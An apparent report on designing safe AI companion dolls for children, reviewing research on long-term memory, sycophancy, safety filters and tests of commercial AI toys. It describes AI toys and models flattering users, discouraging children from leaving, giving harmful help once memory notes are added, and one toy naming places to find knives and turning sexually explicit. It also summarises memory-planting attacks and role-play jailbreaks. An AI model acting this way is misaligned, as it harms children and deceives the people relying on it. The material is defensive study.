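A doll's long-term memory can make it less safe even if nobody tries to misuse it. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models the same harmful requests with and without notes about the user, and tried five memory systems with each model. The notes came from ordinary conversations about hobbies, work and plans, and the software supplied three at a time. An automatic judge counted how often each model gave harmful help.

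| Model | Harmful help without memory | With memory, from the best system to the worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Every memory system made every model less safe on average, with relative increases from 15.8% to 243.7%. The notes seem to make a harmful request look innocent. If a note records that the user enjoys hiking, a dangerous question about fire looks like one about campfires. When the researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as loneliness or money trouble, the models gave more harmful help mainly on requests related to that theme.

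Some of the increases were on subjects that matter a great deal for a child's doll. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful help with 1% of self-harm requests when it had no memory of the user, and with 20% to 40% when it did. In a harder set of requests, worded to suit each user's life, the increase was largest for a simulated user who had lost close relatives and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for comfort, and smallest for a user who mostly talked about daily routines.

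More abstract notes generally did less damage. Mem0, which stores short general statements, had the smallest increase on four of the five models, while systems that keep detailed records of events mostly did worse. The exception was GPT-4o, which did best with A-Mem, one of the detailed systems. The systems also differ in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence for keeping notes brief.

Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the software checks, before answering, which notes might make the request look acceptable and reminds the model not to use them as an excuse. With GPT-4o-mini and a system called MemOS, harmful help fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, lower than with no memory, and the model still used its notes well. With A-Mem, harmful help fell only from 29.7% to 24.1%, and the score for using notes correctly dropped by almost a fifth.

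All the users in this study were simulated adults who made one request at a time. Children add another difficulty, because much of what they say about themselves is pretend. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user first plants a harmless-looking note in the model's memory, such as an invented job or project, and then makes a harmful request that fits it. GPT-5.1 helped with none of these requests when it had no memory and with 11% to 14% when it did. A six-year-old who plays doctors all week could plant such a note by accident. If the software records that the child is a doctor, a later question about medicines may seem to come from a professional.

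### Notes that make the doll agree too much

Memory also increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. If a child says she is stupid at sums and the software stores this as a fact about her, the doll may agree weeks later that number games are not for her.

Zhang and colleagues measured sycophancy with 200 questions, six models and four memory set-ups. Without memory, the models gave sycophantic answers to 19.3% of the questions on average. With memory, they report a range of roughly 37.5% to 44.9%, though their detailed results average 39.8% to 45.1%. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of memory system. GPT-5.1 went from 2.5% to at most 8.5%, while Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%.

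The questions came from the benchmark in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models and reported far worse results. The median failure rate was 97.8% on the sycophancy questions and 53% on a second set, where a note about one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. Gemini 3 Pro failed on every sycophancy question in this test but on only 36% to 44% in Zhang and colleagues' test.

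Much of that gap probably comes from the method. Pulipaka and colleagues placed all of a user's notes in the prompt and counted a question as failed if any one of three replies was bad. If a model fails 44% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in three independent tries is 82%. The researchers had also searched for combinations of notes and questions that would cause failures. Both tests show that notes about a user's beliefs make flattery much worse, but neither figure predicts how often a doll would flatter a child.

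Giving the model fewer notes makes it less sycophantic but also less likely to use helpful notes. Pulipaka and colleagues made the software ignore any note whose similarity to the question fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.6, sycophancy failures dropped from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%. They conclude that the most effective protection is to avoid storing unsuitable notes.

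Zhang and colleagues had more success with MemGate, a small program that filters notes by how well they suit the current question. The software represents a note by 384 numbers, and MemGate multiplies each by a factor between 0 and 1 before the software compares the note with the question. In the earlier cosine example, the question was (0.6, 0.8), the note was (0.8, 0.6) and their similarity was 0.96. If MemGate multiplies the note's second number by 0.1, the note becomes (0.8, 0.06) and the similarity falls to 0.66, so the software is less likely to pick it. On GPT-4o-mini, MemGate cut the misuse of unrelated notes from 27% to 3.5% and slightly improved the use of helpful ones. It takes up 35 megabytes, small enough for a doll that runs offline, but its makers trained it on examples about adults.

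### Safety rules that memory cannot change

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, argue that a personalised assistant should keep its safety limit outside everything it learns, because "safety is not a preference the user may revise". Their system generates several replies and scores each one for how well it suits the user and for risk. It then picks the reply with the best balance of the two scores from those whose risk is below a fixed limit, and refuses if there are none.

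In a dragon game, suppose a soft growl scores 0.7 for suiting the child and 0.1 for risk, while a harsh threat scores 0.6 and 0.3. Subtracting risk from suitability gives 0.6 for the growl and 0.3 for the threat, so the doll growls. After a month of notes about the scary voice, the threat's suitability rises to 1.0 and its total to 0.7, which is higher than the growl's 0.6. A risk limit of 0.2 still rules out the threat, however much the child enjoys it.

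The separate limit is necessary because no memory system can reliably distinguish a genuine change of mind from a joke, a passing mood or a planted claim. In a test by Hossain and colleagues on 480 simulated conversations, a simple system that relied on the most recent statement accepted 86% of genuine changes, but 52% of attempts to plant a false preference affected its replies. Their own system accepted 84% of genuine changes and cut the attack success rate to 11.5%, though the rate rose to 24.7% when the attacker had studied the system. They report that most planted notes still failed to produce harmful output, because nothing in the memory could change the safety limit.

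### Rules for a doll's memory

These findings suggest storing as little as possible, in typed fields that each accept only one kind of entry, such as an animal from the list or a riddle level from 1 to 5. The plush companion needs a field for pretend characters, to remember that the green dragon is called Biscuit. The name is the only free text, so the software should limit it to one or two words and pass them through the filter. A separate label should mark the entry as pretend. The software never stores "loves the scary voice", "is a doctor" or "is stupid at sums", because it has no field for them.

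New entries should also wait for confirmation. Hossain and colleagues' system puts a doubtful claim in quarantine, where it can't influence any reply, and drops it after about 14 days unless something confirms it. A doll could likewise replace the dragon only after a child has asked for octopuses in two separate sessions. The doll can also ask the child, if it doesn't ask too often. Hossain and colleagues' system asks at most one clarifying question in every twelve exchanges.

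Every note needs an expiry date. Hossain and colleagues reduce the software's confidence in a note by the factor e^(−γt), where t is the number of days since anything last confirmed it. They set γ to 0.01 for stable facts, 0.1 for preferences tied to a particular setting and 0.5 for passing goals, so confidence halves in about 69, 7 and 1.4 days respectively. When they let the system learn these rates, the three moved towards a single value and the system accepted fewer genuine changes. For a doll, fixed dates are simpler. A note about a favourite animal might last three months and one about a current game two weeks, and a note about a mood should not outlast the session. A fixed date also removes notes about a growling game that the child keeps returning to, which the forgetting formula in Gupta and Hsu's design does not.

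A parent should be able to read and delete every entry in the doll's memory. Typed fields make this realistic, because a parent can check a dozen short entries in a minute, while a month of transcripts would take much longer. But some children say things about home that would put them at risk if a parent read what they said. The doll should respond immediately by naming a safe adult the child can talk to, and its memory should have no field for storing what the child said.

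Under these rules, a doll with typed fields will miss things that a good friend would remember. For example, Hello Barbie's memory could keep it from mentioning a dead grandmother, but a field for the child's favourite animal can't do that. The maker could add a list of subjects to avoid and let a parent fill it in.

### Who may change the settings

The behaviour of some toys is only loosely controlled. In *I used an AI toy with my child*, from Singapore's Schoolbag, an educator identified only as Mr C describes a toy that cost him about S$40. He scanned a QR code to choose its voice and persona. The default personas included a "virtual partner", which users could make authoritative or sweet. He set the toy up as an English tutor for a four-year-old. When he told it that he was tired, it dropped the vocabulary test, asked about his day and told him jokes.

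Any child who can scan the code printed on the toy could probably choose the same personas, because scanning it does not prove that the user is an adult. Asking for a parent's password would help, but a children's toy should not offer a virtual partner at all. Each persona is in effect a separate generic profile, and the maker has to test it as one.

Permission to change a setting should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The child can choose among approved options by talking. A parent can change the traits within the maker's ranges, switch learning off, and delete entries. Only the maker should be able to change the fixed rules and the list of personas, and only after testing them again. A parent's free-text instructions, like Curio's "custom prompt", do not fit this scheme easily because they can alter almost anything. The software could turn them into settings with defined types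 and show the parent the result before saving it.

### The case for a doll that does not learn

All these precautions raise the question of whether the doll should learn in the first place. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. Learning brings a child only small benefits.
2. Nobody can put a reliable upper limit on its risks.
3. A doll that remembers a child deepens the child's attachment to it, and this may harm the child.
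4. A toy should not have a feature with small benefits and unlimited risks, least of all one that makes it harder for a child to give up the toy.

If all four are true, the doll should have no long-term memory and no learning rule, though it would still need protection against drift within a session. This proposal is narrower than a ban on selling such dolls, and someone could accept it and still think a doll that doesn't learn is a good toy.

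### How much personalisation helps children

Most of the evidence on benefits comes from studies of robots that teach. In *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) placed a small humanoid robot in each of two classrooms for two weeks, with 59 children aged 7 and 8. The children sorted pictures with the robot on a touchscreen to practise times tables, which they knew, and to learn about the Stone Age, which was new to them. One class had a robot that used each child's name, spoke informally, and adapted its movements and performance to the child, while the other class had a robot that did none of this.

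Children in both classes learned, but those with the personalised robot learned more about the Stone Age and seemed to accept the robot more readily. According to *Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (2019), the gain was significant only for the new subject. Each condition had only one class, so differences between the teachers or the classes could also explain some of the gain.

The closest study to a doll at home is *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019). Seventeen autistic children aged 3 to 7 had a robot called Kiwi at home for about six weeks on average. It presented number games at five levels of difficulty and learned which level, and how much help, suited each child. The children who took tests before and after gained about 7 points in each of two maths skills, on a scale where 100 is roughly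 average. This is a moderate effect of just over half a standard deviation.

But personalisation may not have caused that gain. The study had no control group, and the children were also receiving their usual teaching and therapy. They improved whether or not the robot had settled on a suitable level. The robot needed more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, to begin settling, and children who needed easy games were less engaged, possibly because they had to play many hard ones first. Two of the researchers had also had ties to a robot company.

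Yang, Vindolet and colleagues (2023) review more encouraging results in *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction*. In one study, Spanish-speaking students learned more English when a robot chose the order of lessons to suit their skills. In another, children's interest in a robot faded over repeated sessions unless the robot remembered and used earlier conversations. The reviewers also note that researchers have rarely looked for harm.

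Other attempts to personalise robots did not help. Clabaugh and colleagues mention a robot game companion that learned from 15 minutes of interaction and did no better than one that chose its sympathetic responses at random. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot tutor helped people with logic puzzles. Participants preferred the version with more varied behaviour, and the experimenters advised caution about adaptive behaviour. Even the benefit of having a robot is uncertain. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that robots improved children's vocabulary in some studies, but in others children learned no more than those who worked alone with a computer program or a dictionary.

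The first premise is therefore roughly right about learning at school, where the benefits are modest and uneven. It's harder to judge for companionship, which these studies mostly didn't measure. Xiao and colleagues' workshop showed that children dislike a toy that forgets. However, the robots in the two main studies personalised only a few things, such as the child's name, the level of difficulty and the amount of help. Neither study gives a reason to keep free-text notes about a child's life.

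A doll can provide many of these benefits without learning. A parent can type in a name and a favourite animal, and a child can ask for a harder riddle, which is much quicker than playing 100 games. The review by Yang and colleagues includes a study in which people trusted an exercise robot more when it chose the exercises than when they chose for themselves, but extra trust is not obviously a benefit in a six-year-old's doll.

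### Whether the risks have a limit

The second premise holds for free-text memory. In Guo and colleagues' tests, even true and harmless notes made every model less safe, and nobody can test every note that a child's conversations might produce. The premise also holds for a learning rule that changes the model's weights, because a drift limit doesn't keep dangerous replies rare.

The premise is much weaker for typed fields. The three lists for the plush companion give 40 × 5 × 3 = 600 combinations. A maker could test each combination with 50 messages and check all 30,000 replies. If none were bad, the average rate of bad replies to similar messages would very probably be below one in 10,000. Children would still say things that the test left out, but this is also true of a doll that doesn't learn. The names of pretend characters add some risk, so they need a filter.

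### Whether attachment is a harm

The third premise has some support. In the study of a robot that remembered earlier conversations, the children became closer to the robot. The researchers treated this as a success, but critics of learning toys would count it as a danger. Schoolbag also describes a video of a six-year-old in Hunan, China, crying as she said goodbye to an AI toy whose power button had broken. The toy told her that it would always watch over her.

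But attachment does not depend on memory. Mr C's five-year-old son had never used the toy before, and within ten minutes he was asking how it felt and talking to it as he would to a person. His parents ended the session and later got rid of the toy. They worried that he couldn't tell it from a real person, and wiping its memory would not have addressed that. Children also love teddy bears, which remember nothing, and few people think this harms them. None of these studies measured whether a doll that remembers takes the place of friends and family, which is the important question.

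The argument therefore holds against free-text notes and learning rules that reward long conversations, but not against a few typed settings that a parent can read. Even those settings offer only modest benefits, so a cautious maker would sell the doll with learning switched off and let a parent turn it on.

Makers could test whether that is too cautious by comparing three versions of the same doll over several months: one with no memory, one with settings that parents enter, and one that learns typed settings itself. They would need to measure how much the children enjoy the doll and how much time the children spend with other people. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two versions would require about 64 children in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would require nearly 400 in each.

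## Aggressive and inappropriate replies, and how the doll should handle them

Every companion doll needs a way to handle replies that are aggressive or unfit for a child, because even a doll that never learns can insult a child or explain how to light a match. The right way depends on what is wrong with the reply. The doll can soften a growl that is too fierce, but it should not tell a child how to find the kitchen knives, however gently it words the reply.

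### Five kinds of unfit reply

| Kind | What it looks like in a doll | What the doll should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility of the doll's own | It insults a child who has been perfectly polite | Say something kind and carry on |
| Aggression copied from the child | After twenty turns of growling, it threatens too | Answer more calmly than the child spoke, or change the game |
| Dangerous information | It explains where to find matches or how to use them | Give none of it, and send the child to an adult |
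| Sexual content | It describes sexual acts or flirts | Give one true and simple sentence if the child asked, and suggest a parent |
| Pressure to stay or to keep secrets | It pleads when the child says goodbye | Say goodbye, and never ask for secrecy |

When the doll insults a child, it may be imitating the child's own rough language, or it may produce insults without that prompting. The child hears an insult in both cases, but the two causes need different repairs. To tell them apart, the maker can copy the conversation, replace the child's rough lines with mild ones and collect new replies from the doll. If the insults disappear, the doll was imitating the child.

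Dangerous information often comes in a friendly tone, so a filter that looks for hostility will miss it. Daily Voice reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, a stuffed panda from GoLabs gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives.

Sexual content can appear even when nobody asks for it. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's account of a toy that introduced sexual ideas the testers hadn't raised. One unsuitable subject can also lead to another. In Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*, a tester asks the Kumma bear where to find matches, and the bear answers as if asked about dating apps, then moves on to unsuitable romantic talk. A check on the tester's words would have found only a question about matches.

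PIRG also found that two toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. Failing to recognise a goodbye can put pressure on a child too. The Curio toys that Dangol and colleagues gave to children stopped only at the phrase "go to sleep". One boy tried "go to bed", then asked for a two-second pause, but the toy kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A maker can test for this by checking that every phrase on a list of ordinary goodbyes ends the session.

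### When children provoke the doll

Dangol and colleagues recorded children often provoking the toys in two sessions with eight children. The children called the toys ugly and dumb, and one joked about throwing a toy in the ocean. A boy told his toy that he was smarter than it was. It agreed that he was really smart, and he called it a fake. Another boy said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, Curio's rocket toy. Grok misheard "killing Grok" as "killing rocks" and replied with unrelated information. The toys stayed friendly throughout and often apologised.

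Dangol and colleagues think this constant friendliness encouraged the children to go further, because nothing they said had any consequences. They ask whether toys should set boundaries or signal discomfort, as a playmate would. The idea is reasonable, but the study couldn't test it because none of the toys did either. In earlier research they cite, children mistreated robots partly to see how the robots would respond. A child who is curious in this way might have more fun insulting a doll that reacts dramatically than one that doesn't react.

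Another drawback of signalling discomfort is that a six-year-old who hears "You've hurt my feelings" may believe it and feel responsible for comforting a toy. The doll has no reason to apologise, and it can set a boundary without claiming to be hurt by saying, "I don't play name-calling. Shall we find out where the dragon went?"

Children might provoke the toys less if the toys worked better. The boy who wanted to kill Grok also drew it in water as a punishment, explaining that it "did not work" and "did not listen". A child has one less reason to shout at a doll that stops when told to.

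### Sword fights, villains, insults and a balcony

Pretend play often includes violence that harms nobody, and a doll that stopped every pretend battle would be a dull companion. To tell harmless play from harmful talk, it helps to ask who the words are aimed at and whether the child could act on them at home.

In a pretend sword fight, the doll can say "Have at you, Sir Sock!" because the line is aimed at a character and gives the child nothing dangerous to do. It shouldn't say "Hit your brother with the stick", which tells the child how to hurt a real person. If the child says "ow" or "stop", the doll should end the game at once and ask whether the child is all right. Battles in old stories also need care. Gamepressure quotes PIRG's finding that Grok "glorified dying in battle as a warrior in Norse mythology". A doll can tell a child that Norse warriors hoped to feast with their gods after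 death, but it shouldn't praise dying in battle.

A villain in a story has to be a little wicked, so at the plush companion's starting roughness of 0.1, the villain can growl and plot to steal every sock in the kingdom. It may threaten the knight, but never the child, and the doll's ordinary voice should return when the scene ends. The fixed rules still apply to villains, because a wizard who explains which medicines to mix is as dangerous as a doll that does so in its own voice. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, asking a model to play a character who would comply was an effective way to get harmful answers.

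A child who asks the doll for an insult may want a silly game, so the doll can offer to invent ridiculous names for a monster instead of insulting the child. But a child who says "Tell me I'm stupid" after a bad day at school needs the doll's default response to sadness. Even a mild insult from a toy may upset a child. Dangol and colleagues had children finish comic strips about toys, and in one strip the toy called a child a cry baby. One girl drew herself confronting the toy and then fetching her sister to help.

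The balcony case is harder to judge. Mortimer (2026) reports in the headline of *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* that a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony, but gives no cause there. The toy might have a game that repeats whatever it hears, as some talking toys do. The model might also have obeyed an instruction to pass on a message or been playing along. None of these explanations requires the toy to be hostile or to have learned anything.

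An older brother could quickly get the doll to say something dangerous, and a younger child would hear the instruction from a toy they trust. The doll therefore needs a fixed rule against telling a child to do anything physically dangerous, whoever first said the words. The check on its speech has to cover repeated phrases, songs, translations and games such as Simon Says, as well as sentences the model composes. If a new copy of the doll gives the same dangerous instruction, the fault is in the design.

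### Checking the child's words

The software should check the child's words before the model answers, to catch dangerous requests and signs that the child is in trouble. Speech recognition errors limit both checks. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a BBC Wales reporter asking a £75 plush toy to define a word connected with sex. The toy apparently misheard her, replied as if she wanted to harm herself, and told her to call the emergency services. It apologised when she pointed out that she had said nothing about self-harm. The BBC couldn't find out who makes the toy, so nobody has explained the reply.

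When the software is unsure what the child said and its best guess is alarming, the doll can ask the child to say it again. It should ask only once, because a child who has just said something difficult may not repeat it. If the words are still unclear, the doll can say that it didn't hear properly and suggest talking to a grown-up the child trusts.

Most safety checks look for bad requests and bad replies, but a conversation with a child in trouble may contain neither. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, give the example of a girl who asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes. She mentions in passing that her arm has been sore since last night and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper over her mistakes. An ordinary filter has nothing to block, because her request and a good answer about volcanoes are both harmless.

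Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories of harm from 17 safety systems, policies and tests, including the filters that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft offer. The definitions of 30 categories were too vague to classify. The other 144 divided like this:

| What the category describes | Number |
|---|---|
| What the model writes | 104 |
| What the user is trying to do | 25 |
| The user's own situation, or the effect on the user | 15 |
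| Harm that another person is doing to the user | 0 |

Many of the systems mention child abuse only as something the model must not describe or assist. One children's benchmark has a category named for domestic harm and neglect, but its definition also covers only what the model must not say.

In one study, researchers wrote five messages based on how children are known to reveal abuse, and sent each to six consumer chatbots. In one message, a child described the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. All six chatbots recognised the harm and refused. Only one of the other 24 replies recognised harm as clearly. When the child in another message mentioned violence and then took it back, three chatbots still treated it as important and three accepted that it was nothing. None of the 30 replies asked an open question such as "What happened?", although professionals who interview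 children recommend this.

Thirty replies from general chatbots, none of them toys, can't show how often a doll would miss such a remark. A model can also respond well without a category for it, as all six did in the case of the friend. The audit of categories is stronger evidence. It suggests that a standard filter has nothing designed to notice a child who reports being hurt, so a toymaker who buys one has to add that check separately.

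That check also needs an action other than blocking. If the filter suppressed the girl's message about her arm, the doll would respond as if she hadn't spoken. The check should instead trigger the fixed rule for a child who mentions being hurt. The doll says it is sorry that her arm hurts and names a safe adult she can tell, other than her mother's boyfriend. One open question is reasonable, but the doll shouldn't interview her. Leading questions such as "Did he hit you?" could influence what she later tells someone who can help.

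### Checking the draft reply

Suppose the doll and its copies draft a million replies, and 1 in 1,000 is bad. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of the bad replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Good replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All replies | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

About 91% of the blocks (9,990 of 10,980) are mistakes. Good replies outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a small share of good replies blocked by mistake far exceeds the total number of bad ones. A child who hears 100 replies a day would get about one mistaken block a day and one bad reply in nearly three years. With 10,000 such dolls in use, ten bad replies would reach children every day.

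Real filters probably miss more than this. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, cite a 2025 study of conversations between young people and AI in which the best moderation system missed about a third of the risky exchanges. At that rate, about 333 of the 1,000 bad replies would get through. Most of the safeguards in the 100 studies they reviewed were only proposals. When researchers did test a safeguard, they often measured its accuracy rather than whether it protected anyone.

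A maker can reduce mistaken blocks by having a slower, more careful model recheck the blocked replies. Suppose this model releases 90% of the good ones and mistakenly releases 2% of the bad ones. Mistaken blocks fall from 9,990 to 999, while bad replies that reach children rise from 10 to about 30. This is probably a good trade if the bad replies are slightly fierce growls. It isn't a good trade for dangerous information or sexual content, so the software should leave those blocks in place.

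The software can also throw away a blocked draft and have the model write another, which the child notices only as a pause. This works well after a mistaken block, because the next draft will usually pass, but not when the child's question tends to draw bad answers. Suppose nine drafts in ten are bad and the filter misses 1% of the bad ones. A single draft has a 0.9% chance of being bad and getting past the filter. If the software keeps trying until something passes, the reply the child hears is bad about 8% of the time. The software should therefore retry at most once before using a reply that people wrote in advance.

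### Replacing the reply and redirecting the child

Most blocks are mistakes, so most children who hear a replacement reply will have said nothing wrong. Its wording has to suit them as well as the child who asked about matches.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (March 2026) describes how university researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", Gabbo answered with what sounds like a warning, a "friendly reminder" to keep to "the guidelines provided". The university doesn't say why. A filter may have mistaken affection for the start of something unsuitable, or the model may have produced the reply by itself.

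Other replies in the study contained no banned content but were still wrong for the child. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. The researchers note that this may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant. When another three-year-old offered the toy an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. These examples show that a maker has to test for cold replies as well as banned content. The study doesn't show how common such replies are, because it was small and the children were meeting the toy for the first time.

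A good replacement is short, doesn't mention rules and doesn't suggest that the child has misbehaved.

| What the child says | A poor replacement | A better one |
|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | A reminder about guidelines | "That's a lovely thing to say! What shall we play?" |
| "I'm sad" | "Let's keep the fun going!" | "I'm sorry you're sad. What happened?" |
| "Where are the knives?" | "I can't help with that" | "That's one for a grown-up. Go and ask yours, and I'll wait here." |
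| "Say the rude word!" | "That language is inappropriate" | "I don't say that one. I do say 'wobblesocks'." |

When a child says "I love you", it is better for the doll to accept the affection without claiming to return it. One early-years practitioner told the Cambridge researchers that children may bond with a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't".

The answer about knives is a redirection, a reply that declines a subject and leads the child to a safe activity or a trusted adult. Current toys can do this. Stan reports that Curio's Grem steered sensitive questions towards adults, including one about how to run away from home. The New York Times reports in *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* that Grok usually declined questions from PIRG's testers about dangerous items and often sent them to an adult, but it also told them where in a kitchen one such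 item might be. Testers therefore have to read the whole reply, because a toy may answer a question and still refer the child to an adult.

The doll's reply should also depend on why the child is asking. A child who asks about knives may want to cut an apple, and can go back to playing once an adult has helped. But if a child asks how to run away, they may be frightened of someone at home, so the doll should ask what's wrong and name a safe adult before it offers any game.

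### Ending the subject or the session

If a child returns to a dangerous subject after the doll has changed the subject, the doll can repeat the same short answer. It shouldn't give new reasons each time, because a child can argue with those. For name-calling, the doll might state its boundary twice and then end the game: "I'm stopping this game now. We can do riddles or have a rest."

The child should always be able to end a session, but the doll should rarely end one itself. It shouldn't end one when a child is crying or has just said that someone hurt them, even if the child is also swearing. Angry and frightened children can use the same words, and if the software can't tell them apart, continuing calmly does less harm than falling silent.

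### Telling an adult

Immediate physical danger justifies alerting a parent. If a child says they have swallowed a battery, the doll should tell the child to fetch a grown-up now, and the parent's app should sound an alarm. The parent needs to know what the danger is and nothing else from the conversation.

Reports of harm by another person are much harder to detect reliably. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a real report, and the software catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary sessions. In a million sessions it would flag 80 real reports and 9,999 ordinary sessions, so over 99% of the flags would be wrong. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", and Egal and Taskin warn that a sensitive detector would send thousands of ordinary complaints to child-protection services that already receive too many reports. They expect the burden to fall most heavily on the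 families those services serve worst.

The doll's reply and the alert can have different thresholds. The doll can name a trusted adult in response to faint signs, because if nothing is wrong, the child has only heard one unnecessary sentence. An alert needs much stronger evidence, because a mistaken one could start an investigation or get a child punished.

Someone also has to receive the alert. Egal and Taskin point out that telling a parent isn't neutral when that parent may be the source of the harm. The software can't easily exclude that parent, because a child may say only that "he got angry". Trained staff at the maker could review the flags, but strangers would then read a child's most private remarks, and Egal and Taskin see a direct conflict with American and European laws on children's data. Until someone finds a better route, reports of harm by a person shouldn't go automatically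 to the parent's app. As a result, a parent who could have helped may not hear about a bully or an abusive neighbour unless the child follows the doll's advice and tells them.

Some makers favour much wider monitoring. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* quotes Curio's advice that parents "monitor conversations, track insights, and choose the controls that work best for their family". Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, reports that several toy listings advertised "emotional growth tracking". Parents need to know what a toy tells a three-year-old, and the Cambridge researchers recommend keeping AI toys in shared family spaces where parents can listen. A parent who hears the doll give a bad reply can comfort the child at once, which isn't possible when reading a transcript later.

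A ten-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy than a younger child. Saha and colleagues describe how early work on young people's online safety relied on monitoring by adults, while later researchers argued that restrictive methods undermine trust. In a comic strip by Dangol and colleagues, a toy mentioned a child's secret in front of the family. A boy drew the toy in the rubbish, and a girl decided not to tell it any more secrets. Her decision could be a good result if she told a friend or a parent instead, but a child with nobody else to tell would lose their only listener.

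A narrow alert for physical danger is easier to defend than a full transcript, at least for older children. The doll should tell the child when it sends an alert. It should never promise to keep a secret, because it may have to break that promise.

### Finding the cause and repairing the doll

Blocking a cruel reply doesn't change whatever made the doll produce it. Suppose the share of rough replies a doll drafts to an angry child has risen from 5% to 20%. Over 10,000 angry messages, it now drafts 2,000 rough replies instead of 500, and a filter that catches 99% of them lets through 20 instead of 5. The child hears stock replacements for the other 1,980. The learned tendency also shows in replies the filter has no reason to block, such as a soft growl when the child needed comfort. If a learning rule still counts every long and noisy session as a success, the tendency will keep growing while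 the filter hides it.

If the software leaves the blocked draft in the conversation history, the model receives it at the next turn and may continue in the same manner. The software should store the replacement reply there instead.

To repair the doll, the maker first has to find the cause. Suppose a version of the plush companion keeps free-text notes, and it makes a cruel threat during a dragon game. The maker takes a copy of everything the model received before that reply, which a data logger could have kept, and collects 200 new replies from it. It then repeats the test with one part changed at a time. Invented results might look like this:

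| What the model receives | Rough replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Everything, exactly as it was | 44 |
| Everything except the earlier conversation | 40 |
| Everything except the notes about the child | 12 |
| Everything, but with the four traits at their starting values | 43 |
| A new doll's prompt and the child's last message | 10 |

Only removing the notes brings the number of rough replies close to a new doll's, so the cause is in the notes. If resetting the traits had done this instead, the cause would be the learning rule. If the rule changes the model's weights, the maker needs to run one more test with the saved original model. If the new doll had also given about 44 rough replies, the fault would be in the system prompt or the model, and the maker would have to correct every copy. Sometimes no single change helps, because either of two causes is enough to produce the threat. The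 maker then has to remove possible causes two at a time.

Saved copies of the doll's memory help the maker find the night when the rough replies started. With 30 nightly copies, the maker first tests one from the middle of the month. If the doll gives too many rough replies with that copy, the cause is already in it, and the maker tests an earlier copy. If not, the maker tests a later one. Each test halves the number of nights left, so five tests are enough. The maker can then read what the software added that night, perhaps a note that the child loves the scary voice.

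A rollback to the last good copy removes that note and anything the software has merged it into, but the software may write the same note again from a stored transcript unless the maker deletes the transcript too. The rollback also removes harmless notes from later nights, so the software should put back plain facts such as the dragon's name. If a learning rule caused the threat, the maker has to restore the old trait value and also change what the rule rewards, or the next month of dragon games will raise the value again. The parents should hear what the doll said so that they can comfort the child if the threat was frightening.

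The maker then repeats the original test on the conversation that led to the threat and on several similar ones. To check for rough replies, 200 tries per conversation are enough, and the number of rough replies should be close to a new doll's 10. But a repaired doll could easily pass 200 tries and still give a dangerous reply once in 1,000 tries. A tester needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing such a reply at least once.

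## How the limits hold up in tests of toys and models

Consumer groups and journalists have tested AI toys on the market, and researchers have tested language models with simulated children. Some toys stayed within their limits for an hour of difficult questions, and others did not.

### PIRG's 2025 tests

PIRG's researchers bought four toys in 2025, but Robot MINI could not stay online long enough to be tested. For the other three, they set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, while Kumma had no age setting. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, first in brief chats and then in chats lasting from ten minutes to an hour. Finally, the researchers told each toy that they had to leave.

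| | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find dangerous objects | Mostly declined, but answered for plastic bags | Mostly declined, but answered for plastic bags and matches | Answered for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
| Mature subjects, brief chat | Changed the subject | Suggested asking a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Mature subjects, long chat | Kept to its limits | Could not hold a long chat | Became sexually explicit |
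| Being told goodbye | Sometimes objected | Sometimes objected | Accepted it |

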